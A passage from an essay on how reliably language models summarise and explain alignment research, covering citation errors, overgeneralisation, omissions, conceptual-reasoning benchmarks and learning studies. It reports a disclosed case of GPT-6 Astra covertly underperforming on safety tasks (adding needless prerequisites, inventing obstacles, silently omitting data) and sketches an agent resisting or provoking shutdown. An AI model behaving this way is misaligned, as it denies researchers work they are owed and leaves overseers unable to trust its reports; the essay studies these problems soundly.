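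Some of the inaccuracy comes from models citing the wrong passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested clinical answers in which models had to back their claims with exact quotations from their sources. Claude Opus 5 did this fully for only 37.1% of its claims. A second model then searched the sections Opus had read and found the missing evidence for many of the rest, raising the share of supported claims to 85.1%. So most of Opus's claims had a basis in what it had read, but a reader who checked its quotations would often not have found it.

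Language models sometimes cite papers that do not support their claims. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, two model judges read the titles and abstracts of the real papers that three systems had cited. One judge rated 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, and the other rated 10.6% that way. Partial support was much more common. Of the citations from DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of the total, one judge rated 41% as fully supporting the claim and 46% as partially supporting it. A claim that goes somewhat further than its source would often fall into that partial group. Because the judges read only titles and abstracts, they would also miss support that appears only in the body of a paper.

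### One document or many

It matters to would-be distillers where these mistakes arise. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems, each of which divides the work among several components. A searcher condenses what it finds on the web, a researcher turns that into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The study compared sentences from each component with the material that component had received, to separate the mistakes it introduced from those it inherited.

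Components that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In a system called MS-Agent, only 0.9% of the searcher's summary sentences contained a mistake, even though the searcher ran on GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model. The rate was 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which used a different small model, and 62.0% in Nvidia's AI-Q, whose searcher summarised everything a query returned.

Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, and about 31% of those were hallucinations. The judge was again a model, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Still, the difference between summaries of one document and summaries of many is far larger than that uncertainty. An assistant is probably most reliable when someone asks it to explain a single post, and least reliable when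 someone asks it what the field thinks about a question.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole summary. If each claim is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, then a summary of n claims is wholly correct with probability

pⁿ

If a summary makes 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that it contains no errors is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 99.1%, the rate for MS-Agent's single-document summaries, about 76% of such summaries would be free of errors. For 90% to be free of errors, each claim would need to be right about 99.65% of the time.

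Errors are probably not independent, though. A model that misreads a definition may get every claim that uses it wrong. Errors then fall in fewer summaries, but each of those summaries contains more of them. In the extreme case, where each summary is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 98% accuracy per claim would make 98% of summaries entirely right. The arithmetic also applies to people, so a human distillation with the same accuracy per claim is no more reliable.

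How much a single error matters depends on the text. If one fact in a list of 30 is wrong, the other 29 are unaffected, but when each step of an argument depends on the one before, a wrong step can invalidate the conclusion.

### Claims that are too broad

In the main study of overgeneralisation, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, most of them summaries of abstracts from science and medical journals. They counted how many summaries contained a generalised conclusion (one that gave no quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action) and compared this with the count for the originals.

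Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. One abstract concluded that a once-weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it described the drug as safe, which the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote did not.

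Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made matters worse, raising the odds of a generalised conclusion to about 1.9 times those for a plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its summaries with generalised conclusions fell from 31 to 24. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, made a larger difference. At a temperature of zero the odds were 76% lower than at the more usual 0.7, but most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

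Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The increase in probability would be smaller than fivefold, for example from 20% to 55%.

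This is good evidence for the value of an expert distiller, but weaker evidence for the value of an average one. The people in the comparison were specialists writing for specialists, while most alignment distillations of 2022 were by learners. The scoring was also strict. One abstract reported that viral shedding "was frequent" after a first infection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a point for writing that it "is common". Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that some generalisations are warranted and say they did not try to judge which.

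The last tests were in March 2025, and companies have since replaced all the models tested. The newer models in the tests mostly overgeneralised more than the older ones, but Claude did well throughout and a preview version of ChatGPT-4.5 also did better. These results are too mixed to extrapolate to late 2026.

Evidence on later models is less direct. *Generics in science communication* (2026) studied how people and models react to generics, which are claims without a quantity, such as "children like sweets". Models rated scientific generics higher than experts or laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them for that purpose. If models rate the broad version of a claim as more credible, they may keep writing it.

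Current models overstate how much earlier research has covered. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, on questions that new papers set out to answer. Even when the systems were given the relevant earlier papers, independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims that one of those papers nearly matched the question. The sample is small, so the 68% rejection rate is very uncertain. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught most of these mistakes, rejecting 21 of the 26 wrong claims and keeping 9 of the 12 correct ones.

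An alignment researcher would face this problem when asking an assistant whether somebody has already had the same idea. The assistant may name an older post and give a working link, but describe the post as closer to the new idea than it is. In other tests from the same study, the systems often made this mistake in answers that correctly described the question as still open.

Research abstracts may also be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level. The drop is consistent with people using models to write or polish their abstracts, but doesn't prove that they do. It also weakens any test that judges summaries against the abstract,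 because a summary can match an overconfident abstract perfectly and still mislead the reader about the finding.

### What gets left out

Omission is the hardest failure to measure because someone has to know what the summary should have included. One method is to compare a machine's answer with an expert's. Asai and colleagues had doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answer 108 questions that required reviewing several papers. Each answer took an average of 56 minutes. Other experts then compared these answers with machine-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar running on GPT-4o to the human expert 70% of the time, and GPT-4o without retrieval 32% of the time.

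OpenScholar won mainly on coverage, so in this test people left things out more often than it did. Its answers were also 2.4 times as long as the human ones. But when the team cut a sample of them to about the human length, the judges still preferred them or called it a tie in 75% of cases. The judges complained more about its choice of papers, because it sometimes cited outdated ones or missed representative ones.

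The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, enough time to see how much an answer covers but hardly enough to check its sources. An automatic check of the same 108 questions gave the winning version a citation score of 37.5 out of 100. Asai and colleagues think their measure may be too strict, because it doesn't count citations in neighbouring sentences. Even so, experts can evidently prefer an answer whose citations score poorly.

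OpenScholar is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what machines can do, since it was compared with systems that are now two years old. Nature Asia's *人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026), a Japanese summary of the published version, reports that OpenScholar's answers were 6.1% more correct than those of GPT-4o and 5.5% more correct than those of PaperQA2, another 2024 literature tool.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), by Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, tested newer models on a body of literature that the researchers knew completely. The test started from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Of the 102 articles in the review, only 18 discussed the plume at any length, and the other 84 mentioned it in passing.

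Five AI tools searched for the articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. The tools missed many of the articles because they couldn't access them. After the researchers signed in to a university library, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Most alignment writing is free to read, so paywalls should matter less there. But Claude Code also missed some free articles because the publisher's website blocked its automated requests.

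Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to three tools: Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. The tools left out no important articles at this stage, but they failed to show which ones were important, and for a newcomer to a field that is nearly as bad as leaving them out.

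The tools also wrote syntheses of the literature. Two experts scored these without knowing which tool had written which, and found them largely accurate but not very insightful. One expert was the original review's lead author, and his view of what counts as insight may favour the kind of review he would write. Still, the verdict fits the other results. When these recent models had the right documents, factual errors were not their main weakness.

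### What may be different about alignment writing

None of these studies used alignment writing. They drew mostly on medicine and other sciences, plus general questions for web research. The results on links and citations probably apply to alignment writing too, because they concern how the tools work, but the results on overgeneralisation and omission are less certain to apply.

Alignment writers give ordinary words technical meanings. "Scheming", for example, means an AI working against people in pursuit of power, often while pretending to cooperate. A model that drifts towards the everyday meaning will write a sentence that reads well but is slightly wrong. Newly coined terms are riskier still, because they may be defined in only one post.

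A summary can also miss parts of an argument that appear outside the text it covers. Wentworth conceded in the comments under somebody else's post that his *Call For Distillers* had not addressed the main bottleneck, so even a perfectly faithful summary of the call would omit that concession. A journal attaches a notice to a paper it retracts, but a forum post may stay up unaltered for years after its author has abandoned the position. An accurate summary of that post would then misrepresent what the author now thinks.

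A correct summary of a conceptual argument is also harder to define. Peters and Chin-Yee could look for a missing percentage or a change of tense, but this kind of summary may leave out a distinction, and careful readers can disagree about whether the argument depended on it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long essay on whether AI could safely take over alignment research, and put a detailed summary near the start. SummaryBot posted its own summary below, in the name of the EA Forum Team. The essay is a useful example because Carlsmith had already said what he thinks the main points are, though one essay can't show how often such a bot goes wrong.

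SummaryBot's summary keeps most of Carlsmith's hedges. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, and the summary has "a real chance". It also keeps his main proposal, to start with empirical research, and both of his reasons, that people can evaluate such research more easily and that the results would help automate conceptual research.

One claim is more cautious in SummaryBot's summary than in Carlsmith's original. Carlsmith argues that an "alignment MVP" ("minimum viable product") is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the lesser system. He adds that it seems to him much easier, though people could dispute this. The summary has only that it "may be easier". The extra caution is harmless, but the summary omits his argument that the MVP is no harder to build.

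SummaryBot also leaves out part of Carlsmith's reasoning about evaluation. Carlsmith first assumes that the AIs are not scheming, and asks how people could still fail to tell good alignment research from bad. He takes some comfort in the idea that the same difficulty would slow research into making AI more powerful, then explains why that comfort is limited. SummaryBot lists evaluation and scheming as two problems, but omits the assumption and the comparison. Someone who read only the bullet points might think evaluation is hard mainly because the AIs could be cheating. Carlsmith also writes that the problems posed by shortages of data, time and money are extremely serious and that "I don't have fancy responses", while SummaryBot calls them "serious concerns".

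The worst mistake is in a definition. Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as AI labour that *safely* does alignment research at the level of top human experts or above. SummaryBot leaves out "safely" and defines alignment MVPs as "AIs capable of top-human-level alignment research". Much of the essay is about the difference, since an AI capable of the research could still sabotage it or hold back its best work. Carlsmith even expects that an AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of research at that level, and SummaryBot's definition would count that AI as an alignment MVP. The bot's comment is on the same page as the essay, but a reader would have to compare the two definitions word by word to notice the omission.

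## Can a model do the harder parts of a distiller's work?

An accurate summary can still leave readers unable to use an idea. Wentworth wanted distillers who could invent examples, find the intuitive story behind the mathematics and explain what a result is for. Someone who understands an argument well enough to do that may also notice if it is wrong.

The earlier post about an agent that resists being switched off can illustrate each task. Suppose the post is mostly a proof in dense notation. A distiller might invent an example in which the agent gets 10 points for finishing its task, but there is a 20% chance that people switch it off first and it gets nothing. The agent can give up 1 point to disable the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it.

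Intuitively, the agent resists shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. The result matters because programmers could cause this behaviour without giving a machine the goal of staying on.

A designer might remove the resistance by giving the agent 10 points whenever people switch it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10 points and disabling it is still worth 9. But if the agent succeeds at its task only 70% of the time, carrying on is worth 7 points and being switched off is worth 10, so the agent has a reason to provoke people into switching it off. A distiller who tries a second set of numbers will find this flaw, but someone who only puts the proof into plainer words probably won't.

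### What alignment researchers got from the models

In 2024, Abram Demski, who had earlier advertised for someone to help communicate Infrabayesianism, wrote that language models helped him with programming but gave him "garbage" on the mathematical and philosophical kind of technical safety work he usually does. By default, the models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his own points back to him, without adding insights or useful criticism. When they attempted structured reasoning, it was usually wrong and, in his words, "based more on vibes than logic". When he asked a model to organise his ideas into an outline or turn them into mathematics, the results were mostly dull and bad.

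Demski had mainly used versions of Claude older than Claude 3, and he ran no systematic experiments. He worked by typing many pages of loose thoughts into one conversation. A commenter who had never had any success with long conversations got better results by asking a single question and rephrasing it several times. Demski also pointed out that models help beginners more than experts, so his impression might only reflect that he was a worse programmer than safety researcher. Many readers of distillations are beginners, so a model that is useless to Demski could still help them, though they would be slower to recognise garbage.

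Two years later, a LessWrong user asked about newer models in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026). Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned. A researcher who works with David Lorell replied that Lorell tried to hand something to a model about once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. On anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

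Demski and this researcher give similar accounts, and both found models much more useful for code, but only the researcher's later account includes finished proofs. When a commenter asked whether the newer Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had changed anything, the reply was that it was not yet clear. Both models were better at what their predecessors already did fairly well.

By October 2026, at least one alignment writer was getting more help from the models. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a LessWrong post about people who work against their own future selves, says its mathematics was "developed with substantial AI assistance". "Substantial" could mean anything from checking algebra to proposing definitions, so the post shows only that not every writer still finds the models "useless".

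Even if a model is only a better search engine, it is somewhat useful to a distiller, because part of explaining a step in a proof is finding the known fact behind it. However, distillers often work on ideas that only one post has ever stated, and the model can find little about those.

### Why conceptual work is hard to train and grade

Demski was puzzled that models did so much better at programming than at mathematical philosophy, because the two jobs looked alike to him. Both turn a description in ordinary language into a formal specification. The most likely explanation is that a wrong program often crashes or fails a test, while a bad definition of "agent" produces no such error. When a model wrote junk code, Demski could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked.

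The same difference affects training. Developers can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times, run the tests on each attempt and reinforce whatever passes. Software can also check formal proofs. This helps explain how models can struggle with conceptual work in the same year that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*.

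Nobody can run a test on an argument about how an agent should reason about copies of itself, so somebody has to judge it, and good judges are scarce and slow. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) checked their grading by having four to six people independently rate each of about 50 arguments. The group then discussed the arguments for seven to eight hours in total, or about nine minutes per argument. At that pace, 10,000 arguments would need 1,500 hours of meetings, plus the time for the ratings.

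Developers could train on judgements that are easier to collect, such as whether a user liked the answer or whether another model found it convincing. But an argument can be convincing and wrong, so this training may teach a model to sound right even when it isn't. It would also be expected to produce the constant agreement that Demski complains about. A shortage of examples probably adds to the problem, because far fewer people have written about agent foundations than have written code.

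### Noticing that the original is wrong

Cooper and colleagues work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their index combines three tests of conceptual reasoning, which conceptual alignment research depends on.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a text | 60% | about 85 |
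| ACCoRD | States probabilities and preferences, which should be consistent with one another | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

LMCA is the most relevant to distillation. It contains 560 texts that take positions on subjects including philosophy and the risks of advanced AI, along with 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates each argument and is scored on how closely its ratings match those of human researchers. A distiller does something similar when deciding which objections under a forum post succeed.

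A score of 0 on the index means random guessing. The human raters don't fully agree with one another, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6 ± 2.1, as of 10 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues tentatively expect them to start reaching the benchmark's ceiling around August 2027.

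Results on the three tests fit the explanation about checkable answers. DTBench questions have answers that an expert can mark right or wrong, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. The best models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA, where the only standard is an expert's judgement of an argument, and on ACCoRD, which asks, for example, whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The ACCoRD results should concern anyone who relies on an assistant to follow a long argument, because inconsistent beliefs about the steps make its verdict on the conclusion hard to trust.

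LMCA probably overstates how well a model would catch errors unprompted, because it gives the model the objection to rate. In the invented example, a model might correctly rate the objection "the agent could provoke people into switching it off" as strong, yet explain the post without thinking of it. A high score also largely means agreeing with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers who rated some of the same arguments agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them.

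Cooper and colleagues want to improve this skill selectively. They expect that once models can do expert-level work on reducing AI risk, the amount of such work could far exceed what people produce unaided, so it matters how soon this happens relative to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Demski argued for a similar priority in 2024. He proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers and having the researchers correct specific passages of a model's output, which gives the model more to learn from than a thumbs up or down.

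In *define measure and improve reasoning qualities*, the blogger weyxie objects that reasoning also helps a misaligned AI take control, and asks why better conceptual reasoning would favour safety. Cooper and colleagues would presumably reply that safety depends unusually heavily on questions whose answers nobody can check. That is plausible, but an AI planning to deceive its developers would also have to reason without being able to check its answers.

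### Examples and the intuitive story

There is less evidence about whether models can invent good examples. LMCA again comes closest, because Cooper and colleagues can use it to test how well models argue. One model writes a new argument against a text, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the human ratings of the existing arguments. They say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but they have not yet added this test to the index. Some objections are counterexamples, so a good score would suggest some ability to invent cases. But the purpose of a distiller's example is to make a claim clear to someone who doesn't yet understand it, and whether it succeeds depends on the reader.

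Models are probably better at numerical examples than at analogies, because a reader or a short program can check the arithmetic. Choosing the numbers is harder. In the example about the switch, if the model's numbers were always based on the agent finishing its task, every sum would be correct, but the example would still hide the flaw in the design change.

The user who asked about agent foundations hoped that models could give the intuitive story behind their theoretical advances and convey the key insights to skilled people. A model can produce a proof without doing this. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude in November 2026 to shorten a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the report is right, someone who read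 one line of the shortened proof every five seconds would still need over 100 hours to finish, and might end with no idea why the hypothesis is true.

In 2024, the models behind LessWrong's JargonBot had trouble fitting large concepts together. Current models may well do better, but in November 2026 Mowshowitz, whose newsletter follows their progress closely, still called them "remarkably bad" at writing.

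### Saying why a result matters

To explain why a result matters, a distiller has to know what researchers were trying to do before it and what they can do now. This information is often missing from the literature. An alignment post may state a theorem without mentioning that it removes the main obstacle to someone else's proposal, because the intended readers already know.

An explainer that overrated passing mentions, as the tools in the "Spanish plume" test did, would make every result sound important.

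Research taste is the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* summed up the evidence in October 2026 as "AIs are good at the type of research taste we can measure". Taste is harder to measure in conceptual work. Researchers can test a model's taste in machine learning by asking it which of two experiments will work better and then running both. In agent foundations, it may take years to find out whether a definition was useful, and researchers may never agree.

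An assistant can still report why the original researcher thought a result mattered, which would improve on many papers, but an adjunct distiller would ask the researcher directly.

### A dictated draft

A writer can also do the thinking and leave only the prose to a model. In 2026, when LessWrong began requiring writers to label text that a model had written or heavily edited, one user objected. This user dictated posts in full, gave Claude the transcript and samples of their earlier writing, asked it to clean up the text, and edited the result by hand. They were two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts and hadn't noticed Claude adding or omitting any points against their wishes.

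The user later said they had reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them "basically useless", and were rewriting everything by hand. They mostly didn't blame Claude, because the posts explained complicated concepts and the dictation had not been detailed enough to get everything across.

Another writer in the same discussion had a better experience. They used Gemini in much the same way for several popular posts, and the site's moderators thought the posts were fine. The method may suit people who can already say clearly what they mean. If the spoken version skips a step, the model will either leave the gap or guess at what fills it, and fluent prose can make both problems hard to notice.

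The writer knew the subject, had edited every page and was looking for unwanted changes, yet for a time sincerely reported that the method worked before changing their mind. First impressions of machine-edited explanations, even favourable ones, therefore deserve some suspicion. In *AI #168*, Mowshowitz advises writers to ask a model for a list of errors or possible changes and go through it themselves, because a model told only to correct mistakes will replace the writer's style. A list also keeps the gaps in the draft visible to the writer.

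### Can readers trust a model on AI safety?

A model that explains alignment research is explaining work about systems like itself, made by companies like its developer. In 2024, Demski noticed a possible bias in Claude. Whatever alignment problem he discussed with it, Claude tended to enthusiastically offer Constitutional AI as the solution, sometimes with incoherent arguments. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, and Anthropic had used it on Claude. Demski thought the enthusiasm was an unintended result of Anthropic training Claude to know some facts about itself. A newcomer who asked that version of Claude to compare research agendas could have got a biased answer.

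In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed on 4 November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of that September, did less work on safety research than on comparable research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. OpenAI published the finding on its Alignment Research Blog, which it describes as informal updates from its team. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes much of the statement.

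To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the code in each pair was technically identical. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no gap.

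OpenAI then removed some of Astra's attempts to see what was causing the difference.

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without attempts whose written reasoning included a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without attempts whose written reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which Astra expressed some ethical doubt but neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is that Astra was too cautious. OpenAI found no evidence in the written reasoning of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but couldn't rule out motives absent from that reasoning. Some of the affected work involved training models to evade monitoring, which looks harmful out of context. The interpretability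 researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply have said it didn't want to help.

The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good attempts. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders used at that stage gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for either refusing or doing the whole task. OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the problem.

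All of this concerns coding, so it doesn't show that Astra explains safety research badly. Summarising a published argument rarely requires anything that looks like an attack. But the paired tasks differed only in wording, so safety vocabulary alone was enough to make Astra do worse work. One of OpenAI's examples also resembles explanation. A researcher asked Astra to export data that included another model's reasoning, and Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. A reader would struggle to detect that kind of omission in an explanation.

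In OpenAI's internal use, Astra's written reasoning included a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says the true rate of underperformance could be higher, because most of the gap in its coding test involved no such written decision.

The closest evidence about explaining comes from Keltan, who makes videos about existential risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about advanced AI. Keltan said that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into work for MIRI, which could take hours to revise, but not into videos for a youth arts charity. Keltan and Astra had finished about 20 of the charity's videos in an hour. Claude usually got the MIRI videos right the first time. But Keltan also admitted to disliking OpenAI, and a video about existential risk may be harder to make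 than one for a school-age theatre group.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to its safety report, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Researchers could also apply OpenAI's paired method to explanations by giving a model the same argument in safety terms and in neutral terms, then having experts count the assumptions missing from each explanation.

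## Do readers and writers still learn when a model does the explaining?

A good distillation helps both its reader and its writer understand the subject better. A language model could help one learn and hold back the other. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on readers or writers of alignment material, so the evidence comes from studies of students, programmers and paid volunteers.

### Readers who get a summary

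*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of results against learning from summaries, from seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the topic with either Google search or ChatGPT, then wrote the advice. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and got the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.

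*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who used the summaries spent less time learning, and said they learned fewer new things, than people who searched the web. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to person. In the second experiment, both groups got the same facts, so errors in the summaries can't explain the result. Yun's explanation, in an announcement from his university, NMSU, is that search makes people compare and combine sources, while a summary removes that effort.

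Adding web links to the summaries did not remove the difference. People who had a summary were not motivated to open the linked sources, according to *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025). If alignment readers behave the same way, few will follow a chatbot's advice to check its citations.

However, a human distillation also spares its readers the work of comparing sources. If that work is what produces deep knowledge, then Melumad and Yun's results count against a good blog post too. Olah and Carter would presumably answer that readers learn much less from struggling with bad notation than from struggling with the idea. Settling the question would require comparing a model's summary with a human distillation of the same material, whereas Melumad and Yun's experiments compared summaries with web search.

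The results Hedrih describes are also based on what participants said they had learned and on the advice they wrote. Their pay didn't depend on the quality of that advice, so they had little reason to keep reading once they had enough to write something.

Two smaller studies that scored people's knowledge had conflicting results. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who used ChatGPT did worse on a test than people who used Google, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) found higher average accuracy with a language model than with search, which surprised the researchers.

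### When everyone studies for the same time

Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a more careful test in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got an introductory text of roughly 1,300 words and could search for more. Students in half the rooms, chosen at random, could also use AI, and about 70% of them did, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. All the students then took a test without AI. A week later they came back for another test and a second essay, both unannounced and again without AI.

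Experiments like this usually report an effect size, which makes different tests comparable:

effect size = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. An effect of 0.28 standard deviations would move a typical student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile.

| Measure | Effect of being allowed AI |
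|---|---|
| Test on the day | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 0.21 (p = 0.068) |
| Essay on the day, with AI | 0.34 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | 0.24 (p = 0.083) |

The later results measure lasting knowledge, and both narrowly miss the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, though nobody did a week later. Excluding those who admitted breaking the rules reduces the first test's effect to 0.15.

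AI access raised test scores but left students' ratings of their own knowledge unchanged. Self-reports may therefore not reflect what people know, which is a reason for caution about Melumad and Yun's finding that people reported learning less.

The two sets of results may also be compatible. Contractor and Reyes point out that an assistant can change both how long people study and how much they learn per minute, and they designed their experiment to measure the second. Most of their students used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop when they liked, and those with summaries stopped sooner.

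For example, suppose a reader working alone learns one new point a minute, and an assistant raises this by a quarter. With the assistant, the reader learns 75 points in an hour instead of 60, but only 25 if they stop after 20 minutes. Stopping early is sensible for someone who wants to know roughly what ten research agendas are about, but a bad habit for someone who plans to build on one of them.

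That habit may have reduced learning in school and university mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on the easily handed-off problems fell by 25% relative to the others over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The study was observational, and something else may have changed in those years, but the same students' unsupervised work appeared to improve.

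### What separates the good results from the bad

On average, assistants seem to help people learn. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average effect of 0.19. *The calculator analogy*, an essay on using language models well, cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that also found generally positive effects, with important caveats. But the effects vary widely. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models and found an average effect of 0.53, but estimated that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88. Another such tool might therefore seriously harm learning or improve it enormously.

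How people use the tool probably explains some of this. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave all learners the same assistant but randomly steered some learners away from having it do the work. Bastani, Hou, Kreijkes, Bassner and Franco each ran one with colleagues, and Gallegos ran the sixth.

| Experiment | Steering | Effect on later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 |
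| Gallegos | Written guidance | 0.22 |
| Bastani and colleagues | A tutor that withheld answers | 0.18 |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Compulsory note-taking | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Bassner and colleagues | A tutor that gave structured support | No clear difference |
| Franco and colleagues | Written guidance | No rise in exam scores |

A tutor that withholds answers more or less forces the learner to attempt one. That seems to help, but these results don't show that an attempt has to come first, since taking notes helped too. In the successful designs, the learner still had to do something with the material. Just telling people to use the tool well worked in one experiment and failed in another.

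The benefits of tutor-like designs also seem to shrink over time. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students with a guided assistant beat students with no assistant by 23 points on one unaided quiz, but the difference on the final exam could have been due to chance. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a structured learning system with a plain language model in an experiment with about 110 learners. The system's advantage was 7 percentage points straight after the lesson (effect size 0.56) and 4 points after four weeks (0.34). Most of the advantage came from questions with definite answers about practical scenarios. There was less evidence of a benefit in open argument, which is closer to what readers of conceptual alignment research have to practise.

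### Questions that an article cannot answer

Defenders of assistants can reply that a reader who doesn't follow a step in a summary can ask about it, request another example, or say that they have never studied probability. Someone writing a fixed article has to guess what readers know. The alignment researcher who in 2022 wanted someone to sit down and explain other people's posts was asking for roughly this kind of help. The AISafety.info chatbot's levels of answer were a crude attempt at part of it.

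Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment used AI most often to explain concepts. More than half of those allowed to use AI asked it for such explanations, and the group as a whole spent less of its time writing and more of it reading and searching. The overall gain on the first test was close to the average of 0.29 that earlier research found for structured tutoring by people. Because every student had the introductory text, the experiment mostly shows what an assistant adds to a decent explanation and provides little evidence about whether an assistant can replace one.

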